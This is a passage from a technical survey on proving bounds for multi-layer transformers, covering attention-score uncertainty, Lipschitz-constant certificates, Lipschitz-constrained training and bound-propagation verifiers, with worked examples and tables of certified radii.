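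For a fixed token at the start, $\Delta k$ is zero, but the score still changes through $\Delta q\cdot\bar k$. For a free token, the last three terms can all vary, and the final one, a product of two unknowns, can make the exact worst case computationally hard. Ataei measured the effect of a moving query on GPT-2 small by perturbing all the tokens that a head reads, with the query held fixed and with it moving too. The moving query made the range of possible attention weights about 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

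A moving query also gives the free tokens an indirect way to affect the answer. Suppose a second-layer head does not attend to the free positions. Its query may still depend on the free text through layer one, so the free text can determine which *fixed* token the head attends to. If one fixed token's value favours the answer "yes" and another's favours "no", the free text decides the answer. The proof must therefore bound how far attention can shift among the fixed tokens, as well as show that the free tokens' share of attention is small at every layer.

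An inequality from Ataei helps here. If the scores change from $s$ to $s'$ and the attention weights from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$\sum_j |a_j - a'_j| \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(\max_j (s_j - s'_j) - \min_j (s_j - s'_j)\Big).$$

Raising all the scores by the same amount does not change the attention weights. A change in the query therefore affects the weights only to the extent that it raises some keys' scores more than others'.

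### Scores and values come apart

At layer one, every candidate token has one score and one value vector. The published algorithm maximizes the two separately, so its worst case may combine one token's score with another's value. A program could avoid this mismatch by keeping each token's score and value paired in its list. At layer two there is no such list. The score and value at a free position both depend on the same uncertain vector, and storing a separate interval for each discards the information about which combinations occur.

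Suppose a head attends to two tokens. The first has score 0 and value 0. The second has a score that can rise from −0.25 to 0.25, and its value falls steadily from 2 to 1 as the score rises. The second token's attention weight then lies between 0.438 and 0.562. The largest output the head can produce is 0.438 × 2, or 0.88, when the second token's score is −0.25. Bounding the weight and the value separately gives 1.12, because it combines the highest weight with the highest value.

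Ataei uses a family of examples like this one to prove that the excess shrinks only in proportion to the size of the perturbation. The output's range shrinks in the same proportion, so a smaller perturbation doesn't make the bound tighter relative to that range. A better calculation from the same two intervals can't remove the excess either. If the score and the value varied independently within those intervals, the true maximum would be 1.12, and a bound computed from the intervals alone must cover that case.

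In a two-layer model, the mismatch involves more than one token. A single free string determines the query and all the keys and values at layer two. With separate intervals, the program can combine a query that only one string produces with keys from a different string. It can also vary the scores of 399 fixed tokens independently, although they all depend on the same query.

### Orderings no longer fit in a table

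When 25 free tokens may change only their order, the one-layer algorithm's linear program uses a table of 625 numbers, one for each token's contribution at each position. At layer two, a token's contribution at a position also depends on which tokens come before it and in what order. If the 25 tokens are all different, a given token at the 13th free position can follow about $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ sequences of the others. Without position encoding, the first layer would ignore the order of the earlier tokens, but there would still be 2.7 million possible sets of them.

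The linear program can still run on intervals. If each entry of the table is the largest contribution that a token could make at that position, the program's maximum is a valid upper bound. But there may be no ordering that reaches it, because one entry may be attainable only if a particular word comes early in the sentence, and another only if the same word comes late.

The query also stops being constant, because attention in the first layer makes its vector depend on the order. In the published model, the normalization becomes uncertain again, since the first layer's output vectors can have a different mean and variance for each order.

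### The recursion

These effects combine into a recursion for the query's deviation. Let $\delta_\ell$ bound how far any coordinate of the query's residual stream can differ between two inputs after block $\ell$, with $\delta_0 = 0$. Let $A_\ell$ bound the same difference for the summed output of the attention heads in that block, and let $L_\ell$ be the Lipschitz constant of the normalization and feed-forward network together. In a model like GPT-2, where the feed-forward network reads attention's output,

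$$\delta_\ell = (1 + L_\ell)\,(\delta_{\ell-1} + A_\ell).$$

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which passes the deviation on unchanged. The bound therefore cannot decrease from one block to the next, even if a later block of the real model erases the deviation.

To get $A_\ell$, the program bounds each head, multiplies by the norm of that head's part of $W_O$, and adds the results. The bound for one head is close to the one-layer formula:

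$$T\,R_{\text{fix}} \;+\; p_q\,\lVert V\rVert\,\eta \;+\; 2\,\phi_{\max}\,R_{\text{free}} .$$

As before, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest share of attention that the free tokens can get, and $R_{\text{fix}}$ and $R_{\text{free}}$ are the largest coordinates of the value vectors. The middle term covers the query's own value, where $p_q$ is the most attention the query can pay to itself and $\eta$ is how far its normalized vector can move. $T$ is the total change in the weights on the fixed tokens. These tokens can lose attention to the free ones, and attention can shift among them. Splitting the change in this way and applying Ataei's inequality to the shift gives

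$$T \;\le\; (\phi_{\max} - \phi_{\min}) + (1 - \phi_{\min})\,\frac{\rho}{2},$$

where $\rho$ is the most by which the change in one fixed token's score can exceed the change in another's.

At layer one, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are zero, and the bound reduces to the one-layer bound. From layer two on, $\delta_{\ell-1}$ makes both positive. It also widens the score intervals, which raises $\phi_{\max}$ and therefore $\delta_\ell$. If a third layer follows, the free positions need a similar recursion, with a separate bound for each token. After the last block, the program multiplies the query's deviation by the Lipschitz constant of the final normalization and unembedding, and compares the result with half the gap between the two largest logits.

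The factors $1 + L_\ell$ multiply from block to block, so Lipschitz growth alone makes the bound loose for deep models. The attention term can make the bound useless with only two layers.

### What an uncertain score costs

Suppose all 425 scores at the second layer are really 0, but the program knows each of them only to within $\pm w$. It has to allow for the free tokens all scoring $w$ while the fixed ones all score $-w$. The largest possible share of the free tokens is then

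$$\phi_{\max} = \frac{25e^{w}}{400e^{-w} + 25e^{w}} = \frac{1}{1 + 16e^{-2w}} .$$

| $w$ | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share | Fixed tokens needed to keep the largest share at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 6% | 400 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 32% | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 77% | about 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 96% | about 161,000 |

The free tokens really get 6% of the attention in every row. Only the program's knowledge of the scores differs.

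The bound on the head's output gets worse even sooner than you would expect from the table. If all coordinates of the value vectors lie between −1 and 1, and we ignore the small term for the query's own value, the bound is 0.12 with exact scores. At $w = 0.1$ it is 0.35, and more than half of that comes from attention shifting among the fixed tokens. At about $w = 0.7$ it passes 2 and becomes vacuous, because two weighted averages of numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

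Small changes to the tokens can produce uncertainty of this size. On short prompts, Ataei let every token that a GPT-2 head reads move by 1% of its length. In the median case, the possible values of the most uncertain attention weight spanned 2.65 on the logarithmic scale. This span can be at most $4w$, so $w$ was at least 0.66. In the example above, that would put the largest share at 19% or more. Letting the tokens move by 2% gave a span of 5.24, which would put the largest share at 46% or more.

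A first-layer bound is often much looser than 1% or 2%. In the earlier one-layer example, the free tokens could take at most 14.5% of the attention, and each coordinate could change by at most 0.44. This bound would be enough to prove overwhelming in a one-layer model whose top logit leads by 18. But it leaves each coordinate uncertain by 0.22 in either direction. If the coordinates are around 1 in size, the total uncertainty is about 20% of the vector's length, ten times the larger of Ataei's two perturbations, and the second layer would have to take that as its input.

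To keep $w$ at 0.1 or below, the first layer's output would have to be known to within about 0.16% of its length, because in Ataei's measurements the logarithmic span was about 250 times the relative size of the perturbation. With equal scores and values no larger than 1, diluting 25 free tokens enough to reach that precision would take about 15,000 fixed ones, and GPT-2 accepts only 1,024 tokens. This estimate combines an invented example with measurements from one trained model, so it is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

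A long enough prompt can nevertheless overwhelm a model with several layers. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the prompt is much longer than the task, a causal transformer without layer normalization gives, with high probability, the same answer to all queries of the same length with the same last token. (A "query" in the paper is all the text after the prompt.) The proof goes layer by layer, as the recursion does, and its bound on the change shrinks in inverse proportion to the prompt's length. The theorem is not a certificate, because Yu and colleagues don't compute the length at which a particular trained model is overwhelmed. That length depends on the constant in the bound, which can be very large because the free tokens' share of attention can grow exponentially with their scores at every layer.

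## How loose are bounds built from Lipschitz constants, and can training tighten them?

The extension to deeper models that Stambler and colleagues suggest, and expect to be too loose, is simple in itself. A program bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplies these bounds to get a constant $K$ for the whole model. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks designed around such constants, state the certificate that follows. If the top logit leads by $m$ at some input, the top token stays the same for every input within a Euclidean distance of

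$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K} .$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because one logit can fall while another rises. Once $K$ is known, each certificate requires only one run of the model.

### The product over layers

A residual layer computes $x + h(x)$. If $h$ stretches distances by at most $L$, the layer stretches them by at most $1 + L$, as in the recursion for the query token. Constants multiply when layers follow one another, so a stack of $N$ layers has

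$$K \le (1+L_1)(1+L_2)\cdots(1+L_N).$$

*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the same two rules to show that a transformer with restricted inputs has a finite Lipschitz constant. The table gives the product of the layers' constants when every layer has the same constant $L$. The values of $L$ are invented, and the largest GPT-2 has 48 blocks.

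| $L$ of each layer | 2 layers | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 97 |
| 1 | 4 | 4,096 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 10 | 121 | $3.1\times10^{12}$ | $9.7\times10^{49}$ |

With $L = 1$ and a lead of 10, the certified radius is 1.8 for 2 layers, 0.0017 for 12 and $2.5\times10^{-14}$ for 48. Each transformer block contains two residual layers, so the product for a 12-block model has 24 factors.

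The product of the layers' constants is exact if every layer stretches the same direction by its full factor, for example if $h(x) = x$ throughout. Otherwise it can be far too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and the next doubles the second, the true constant is 2, but the product is 4. If $h(x) = -x/2$, each layer $x + h(x)$ halves all distances, so 12 layers shrink them by a factor of 4,096. But the bound uses only the Lipschitz constant of $h$, which is 1/2, so it allows each layer to stretch distances by $1 + 1/2$, and 12 layers by about 130.

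### The constant of an attention layer

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a useful bound only if every constant is finite. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no finite constant when its inputs are unbounded. For example, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, $R$ and $-R$, and each token is its own query, key and value. For the token at 0, all three scores are 0, so each token gets a third of the attention and the output is 0. If that token rises slightly above 0, attention shifts from $-R$ to $R$, and the output rises $(1 + 2R^2)/3$ times as fast as the token. This factor is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$, so no single constant covers every $R$.

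In a real transformer, layer normalization limits the size of the vectors that attention reads. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, use this limit to get a finite bound. For one head with a causal mask, $n$ tokens and no token vector longer than $R$, they prove

$$K_{\text{attn}} \le \sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\,\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1) + n}\,.$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Distances are Euclidean over all positions together. For pretrained GPT-2 and BERT, Castin and colleagues put a lower bound on $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ at roughly 100 to 1,000. If $\lVert A\rVert R^2 = 100$ and $\lVert V\rVert = 1$, the bound for a text of 425 tokens is about 3,600. Twelve residual layers with this constant give a product of about $4\times10^{42}$, before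 counting the feed-forward networks or the other heads.

The bound grows with the square root of the text's length because every position can attend to the same token. If that token moves by 1, all $n$ outputs can move by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of attention without a mask can grow this way at the lengths used in practice. When $V$ is the identity, some inputs give a constant of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, which is about 10 for 425 tokens. They also give a bound that does not depend on length, but it is exponential in $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ and would be about $10^{89}$ in the example.

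The bound's growth with length also depends on the measure of distance. If the distance between two texts is the largest change at any single position, the $\sqrt n$ disappears. But changing 25 tokens out of 425 then counts as much as changing all 425, so this distance does not reflect the dilution that the one-layer proof relies on.

### Softmax and layer normalization

The softmax contributes little to these numbers. Many papers assume that its Lipschitz constant is 1, but Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that it is exactly 1/2 in every standard norm. The weight $a_i$ on token $i$ changes at a rate of $a_i(1-a_i)$ with the token's own score and $-a_ia_j$ with the score of another token $j$. The absolute values of these rates add up to $2a_i(1-a_i)$, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at $a_i = 1/2$. This proves the bound when changes are measured by their largest coordinate,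 and an interpolation inequality extends it to the other norms. Nair also gives a numerical example in which the ratio of output change to input change comes within a ten-millionth of 1/2. Using 1/2 instead of 1 improves a 12-layer product by at most a factor of 4,096, which is minor next to $10^{42}$. This agrees with Ataei's view that the difficulty lies in the product of query and key.

Layer normalization can be much worse. Because it divides by the standard deviation, it can multiply a small change, leaving out the learned scale, by up to

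$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}+\varepsilon}} .$$

The factor is about 1 at a variance of 1 and about 10 at a variance of 0.01. As the variance approaches zero, only $\varepsilon$ limits the factor, and at the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ the limit is 316. A bound for all inputs must use 316, even if no text ever produces a token with such a small variance. Layer normalization makes attention's constant finite, but over 12 attention layers it multiplies the product by another $10^{30}$.

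### Global and local constants

The constants so far are *global*: they hold for every input, or for every input up to a certain size. The *local* constant at a single input is the largest factor by which the function stretches very small changes to that input. The global constant can be much larger than the local one. In a head whose value matrix is the identity, a sequence of identical vectors has a local constant of exactly 1, while other sequences of 425 vectors reach about 10 or more.

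Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG News. In most cases, the constant of an attention layer grew with the number of tokens $n$ roughly like $n^{1/4}$, which is slower than the worst case. It did grow like $\sqrt n$ when they fed artificial sequences of vectors, constructed to be difficult, directly into the attention layers. In pretrained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed $\sqrt n$ even on real text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vectors after normalization, which appears to vary with the length of the text.

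A proof needs the largest local constant over the whole set of inputs (or over a convex set that contains it). The constant at one input isn't enough, because the function may be steeper a short distance away. If one token holds 99% of the attention, Nair's formula gives a local constant of about 0.02 for that weight. But if another text in the set splits the attention evenly between two tokens, the constant is 0.5 there. Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ordinary feed-forward networks, according to results that Castin and colleagues cite.

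Researchers therefore sometimes assume Lipschitz bounds that they cannot prove for trained models. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a transformer with extracted approximations and bounds the resulting error. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that it never stretches distances, the errors of the blocks add up. Otherwise, later blocks can magnify earlier errors. Nobody can yet prove that all blocks of a real transformer meet this condition in a useful norm, so *BlockCert* assumes it. It has certified local Lipschitz constants only for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama.

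### Building the bound into the model

One can also design a model that is easier to bound. Kim and colleagues replaced the inner product of query and key with a score based on the distance between them. In the example with tokens 0, $R$ and $-R$, the query then puts almost no weight on the other two tokens when $R$ is large, because they are far away, so the output no longer swings between them. This *L2 attention* has a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bound still depends on the length of the text but not on the magnitude of the inputs. Kim and colleagues tried L2 attention in a character-level language model, which they used to test a reversible form of attention.

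*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changed more of the architecture, with the aim of training vision models stably. Its normalization subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and its attention compares the directions of queries and keys but not their lengths. It also weights each layer's contribution to the residual stream and starts training from matrices with controlled norms. The matrices can still grow during training, so the Lipschitz constant may be much larger at the end than at the start.

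Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limit the matrices throughout training. After every step, they reduce any matrix that stretches vectors by more than a chosen cap. They use the Muon optimizer, which changes each matrix by a known maximum amount per step, so the cap is easier to enforce. Their models have no layer normalization, and a model with $N$ residual layers replaces $x + h(x)$ with

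$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,h(x).$$

If $h$ has a constant of at most 1, so does this weighted average, and the product over any number of layers stays at 1. Attention scores are divided by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as queries, keys and values have norms of at most 1. (The norm here is the root mean square of a vector's coordinates, at the position where it is largest.)

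Training to tighten the bound works well on a small scale. A transformer with three blocks and about 2 million parameters predicted 60% of characters in Shakespeare correctly, with a Lipschitz constant below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also trained two small image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,600. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

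At 145 million parameters, the cost is much higher. Accuracy here is the share of correctly predicted next tokens in internet text.

| Model | Bound on the constant | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer design, retrained by Newhouse and colleagues | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Matrix norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
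| Matrix norms capped at 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Matrix norms capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

Matching the baseline required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. The model with a bound of 10 gets only about half as many tokens right as the baseline. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis from two months before the paper, reports larger bounds for the same accuracies: 4 for the Shakespeare model, 600 for the model with 21% accuracy, and $10^{274}$ for the model with 39.4% accuracy.

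The LipsFormer row is for a modified version of LipsFormer. The official code sets a small constant in the attention formula to zero, which may rule out any finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ instead. They also switched to the Muon optimizer because an exact replication reached only 22.7%.

### Where 264 powers of ten come from

In the formulas of Newhouse and colleagues, attention has a constant of at most

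$$\max\!\big(1,\ \lVert v\rVert\max(\lVert q\rVert,\lVert k\rVert)\big).$$

If every matrix's norm is capped at 1, the vectors never exceed norm 1 and the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. If the cap is 16, each layer may enlarge the vectors, and the next attention layer's constant grows with the square of their norm, so the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the depth.

The published formulas give a bound of about $10^{274}$ before the output layer for a model with 12 attention and 12 feed-forward layers whose matrices all have norm 16. About 221 of the 274 powers of ten come from the possible growth of the vectors, whose norm could reach $10^{20}$ by the end of the last block. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest coordinate Newhouse and colleagues observed was 160. The model operates far from the worst case that the bound allows for, so most of the looseness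 comes from the method. Even a proof that no vector exceeds norm 1 would only lower the bound to about $10^{53}$.

A certificate should also use the measured norms of the final matrices instead of the cap, because Newhouse and colleagues enforce the cap with an approximation, and in practice the norms exceed it by around 10%. If every matrix's norm were 10% over the cap, the calculation above would give $10^{296}$.

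### Would a small constant be enough?

A small Lipschitz constant means little without the corresponding lead. Dividing all logits by 10 divides both $K$ and the lead by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Newhouse and colleagues report constants and accuracies for their language models, but no certified radii.

For a network without bias terms, like their Shakespeare model, the certified radius can never exceed the norm of the input, which is at most 1 in these models. An all-zero input gives all-zero logits, so the norm of the logits at any other input is at most $K$ times the norm of that input. This limits the lead to a multiple of $K$ times the input norm, and $K$ cancels when we divide the lead by it to get the radius. Two embeddings of norm 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so the constant, however small, cannot certify that replacing one of these tokens with the other leaves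 the prediction unchanged.

More generally, a useful language model has to react to some single words. Suppose that in one text, changing a word moves the "yes" logit from 5 above the "no" logit to 5 below it, and the embeddings of the two words are a distance $d$ apart. The difference between the logits has changed by 10 over that distance, so $\sqrt2K$ is at least $10/d$. In any other text, the certificate can cover a change of size $d$ only if the top logit leads by at least 10. Replacing 25 tokens, each by a token at distance $d$, is a Euclidean change of $5d$ and requires a lead of at least 50. These requirements hold even for the exact global constant, so neither a better estimate nor a better training method would avoid them.

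A global constant does not depend on the fixed string, so it has to allow for texts in which a single word decides the answer, even if the fixed string would prevent that word from having much effect. A proof of overwhelming needs a constant that covers only changes to the free tokens, with the fixed string in place. That constant may be small even if the model is very sensitive on other inputs. None of the constrained models above has such a certificate for free text.

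Constrained transformers have been used more to produce certificates in computer vision. According to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), much of the work on certified robustness is in that field. A certificate with a small radius is useful for images because every image within that radius is a possible input, whereas most vectors in a small ball around a word's embedding are not.

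## How far do bound-propagation verifiers get on several layers?

*Bound propagation* starts from a particular set of inputs and works through the network one operation at a time, bounding the values each coordinate can take, instead of using one constant for every input. This gives an interval for the logit margin, and verification succeeds only if the whole interval is positive. Most verifiers built for transformers work this way, but they differ in how much information they keep about the relations between coordinates.

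### Three bounds for one small network

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the network

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The true range of $y$ is 0 to 2.

*Interval propagation* stores only a lowest and a highest value for each number. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. But $y$ cannot reach 4, because $x_2$ would have to be 1 in the first sum and −1 in the second. Interval propagation ignores this conflict, and it does the same in any matrix multiplication. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) states that if the inputs can move by amounts $r$ around their centres, the tightest box around $Ax$ has half-widths $|A|r$. Here $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$, so positive and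 negative weights no longer cancel. For example, a $256\times256$ rotation whose entries are all $\pm1/16$ preserves every distance, but it makes each side of the box up to 16 times as long.

*Linear bounds* keep one linear function below each number and one above it. CROWN, a 2018 verifier for feed-forward networks, made this approach standard. For $a$ between −2 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is at least 0 and at most $a/2 + 1$. Adding the upper bounds for the two ReLUs gives

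$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3 .$$

Here $x_2$ cancels, because the program still knows that the same $x_2$ enters both sums. The result is a range of 0 to 3.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a *zonotope* as a set with a centre and several directions, along each of which a point may move by any multiple between −1 and 1. Matrix multiplication turns a zonotope into another zonotope with no loss of precision. A ReLU needs an extra direction to cover the approximation error, so the program writes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = a/2 + 1/2 + e/2$ with a new unknown $e$ between −1 and 1. Two ReLUs add two unknowns, giving $y = x_1 + 1 + e_3/2 + e_4/2$, which lies between −1 and 3. The lower bound is worse than the one from intervals because a zonotope's upper and lower bounds on a ReLU must have the same slope.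 A program can keep both the zonotope and the intervals and take the better bound on each side.

According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), zonotopes were used to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous and discrete behaviour, before they were applied to neural networks in 2018. The number of directions in a zonotope grows with every nonlinear unit, so in practice programs occasionally drop some directions and enlarge the zonotope to compensate.

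### Planes for a product

An attention score multiplies two uncertain numbers, which never happens in a feed-forward network. Suppose a query coordinate $x$ lies between 1 and 3 and a key coordinate $y$ between 2 and 4. Then $(x-1)(y-2)$ and $(3-x)(4-y)$ cannot be negative, and expanding them gives two planes below the product:

$$xy \ge 2x + y - 2, \qquad xy \ge 4x + 3y - 12 .$$

In the same way, $(x-1)(4-y) \ge 0$ and $(3-x)(y-2) \ge 0$ give the upper planes $4x + y - 4$ and $2x + 3y - 6$. The table compares the lower planes with the product.

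| $(x, y)$ | $xy$ | First plane | Second plane | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4) | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which always uses the first plane as the lower bound and $4x+y-4$ as the upper bound. Taking the larger of the two lower planes at each point would give a tighter bound, but that bound has a crease, so it isn't linear. Liu and colleagues point out that carrying both planes through the network would make the number of bounds grow exponentially.

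The verifier BuFFeT (Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) both use a weighted average of the two planes, with weights chosen to suit the property being proved. Huang and colleagues observe that every such plane has the same mean distance from $xy$ over the rectangle, equal to the product of the half-widths of the two intervals, which is 1 here. The choice of weights can still matter because the planes are tight in different places, and only one part of the rectangle may affect the final margin. Huang and colleagues also try a second family, the tangent planes of the convex quadratic function that fits most closely below $xy$. That function has a mean gap of 2/3 in this example, but its tangent planes did worse than the weighted averages in most of their tests.

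If a zonotope represents $x = 2 + e_1$ and $y = 3 + e_2$, their product is $6 + 3e_1 + 2e_2 + e_1e_2$. A zonotope can't represent the last term, so the simplest rule replaces it with a new unknown between −1 and 1. This puts $xy$ between $3x+2y-7$ and $3x+2y-5$, and the lower bound is the average in the table. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that polynomial zonotopes, which keep terms like $e_1e_2$, are exact for multiplication. Zhang and colleagues use polynomials for the same reason in their work on GPT-2 small.

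The error in bounding a product depends on the widths of the two intervals multiplied together, so bound propagation works well when the intervals are narrow and gets worse quickly as they widen. In GPT-2 small, each attention score is a sum of 64 products, and their errors also add up. Ataei found that CROWN's bounds were typically four to twenty times as loose as those from a method that treats the whole head together.

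### The softmax

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into simpler steps. They bound each exponential between two lines, add the exponentials, bound the reciprocal of the sum between two lines, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal using the planes above. Every step loosens the bounds. For example, when a score can range from −1 to 1, the upper line has a value of 1.54 at a score of 0, where the exponential is 1.

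Bounding each attention weight separately also ignores that the weights sum to one. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anything from −1 to 1. Any one of the weights can reach about 0.787. If the verifier uses this maximum for every weight, its upper bound on the output is $3\times0.787 + 1\times0.787 \approx 3.15$, even though a weighted average of these values cannot exceed 3.

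According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT, a zonotope verifier by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), restores the constraint on the sum. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, goes further and derives convex bounds for the softmax as a whole. Wei and colleagues tested linear versions of these bounds on three attention networks for handwritten digits, using 500 test images, and on a transformer that classifies film reviews. In both cases they verified more inputs with the new bounds than with the older linear ones.

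*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves the case of fixed values and separate score intervals exactly. It proves that the largest output always occurs when some number of the highest-value tokens have their highest scores and all the other tokens have their lowest. For $K$ tokens, this leaves $K+1$ candidates to check, and sorting the values takes most of the time. In the three-token example, the four candidates give 1.33, 2.47, 1.87 and 1.33, so the maximum is 2.47. No sound method that uses only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound.

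How much this helps depends on the model. On synthetic attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens, the exact solution reduced the gap between the certified bound and the best attack by only 13–20%, compared with the bounds of Wei and colleagues. On real images, the improvement over CROWN was sometimes large. For a model that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 using 16 image patches as tokens, CROWN certified 20% of the correctly classified images against changes of up to 0.03 in every pixel, and the new verifier certified 78%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the shares were 3% and 13%. For a Fashion-MNIST classifier with a complete attention and feed-forward block, which classified 71% of the unperturbed images correctly, they were 6% and 14% at the same perturbation. All of these models have a single block and no layer normalization, so the experiments don't show how the method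 performs on deeper models.

### Certified radius against depth

In 2020, Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers with one, two and three layers on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. The models have four attention heads, a width of 256 in the attention layers and 512 in the feed-forward layers. In the main test, they perturb the embedding of a single word, as Liu and colleagues do. The published radii are averages over ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens, with each position perturbed in turn.

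For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary at the chosen position and measured the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. The true radius can't be larger than this distance, but it may be smaller, because a vector that isn't any word's embedding might change the label at a shorter distance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the setup with newly trained models and 20 sentences from each dataset. They used Shi and colleagues' planes as the fixed planes and the weighted averages as the optimized planes. Each radius in the table is an average Euclidean distance for one changed word.

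| Dataset and method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp**, Shi and colleagues: intervals | 0.00031 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ |
| Linear bounds | 0.483 | 0.149 | 0.072 |
| Nearest word that changes the label | 1.005 | 1.103 | 1.090 |
| **SST**, Shi and colleagues: intervals | 0.00027 | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ |
| Linear bounds | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.173 |
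| Nearest word that changes the label | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| **Yelp**, Huang and colleagues: fixed planes | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| Optimized planes | 0.323 | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| **SST**, Huang and colleagues: fixed planes | 0.466 | 0.329 | 0.271 |
| Optimized planes | 0.468 | 0.336 | 0.279 |

The radius certified by interval propagation shrinks by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer. Linear bounds do far better, but on Yelp their certified radius for three layers is still only about a seventh of the radius for one. The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes, so the deeper models don't seem more fragile to word replacement, and most of the decline probably comes from the bounds. The enumeration can't settle this because it tests only real words.

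With the same fixed planes, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of 6.7 over the two added layers in the Yelp models of Shi and colleagues, but by only 2.4 in those of Huang and colleagues. Different training runs and different sentences can evidently change the rate a lot. If each rate continued to 12 layers, the radius would be around 0.00001 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. Three data points can't support much of an extrapolation, but the decline would have to be much slower for the radius to be useful at GPT-2's depth.

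Shi and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization in all their models, because it loosened the bounds and accuracy was about the same without it. BuFFeT's standard models also omit it. A certificate for a model like GPT-2 would have to include that division. Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly.

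DeepT's zonotopes do not improve on these radii. Huang and colleagues judge DeepT to be much faster than the linear bounds of Shi and colleagues, but no tighter.

### What does optimizing the planes buy?

Huang and colleagues' weighted averages increase the average radius by 5% to 9% on Yelp and by 0.5% to 3% on SST, with the largest gains at three layers. They claim in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, but their results show only that it certifies a larger radius than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. Checking one radius for a three-layer model takes up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for fixed planes, and finding the largest radius takes about 15 checks.

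Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on deeper models, with up to six layers. For each of the two datasets, they used a TinyBERT and four standard models with width 512 and eight heads, making ten models in total, with 140 verification tasks each. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the word's coordinates (the $\ell_1$ norm).

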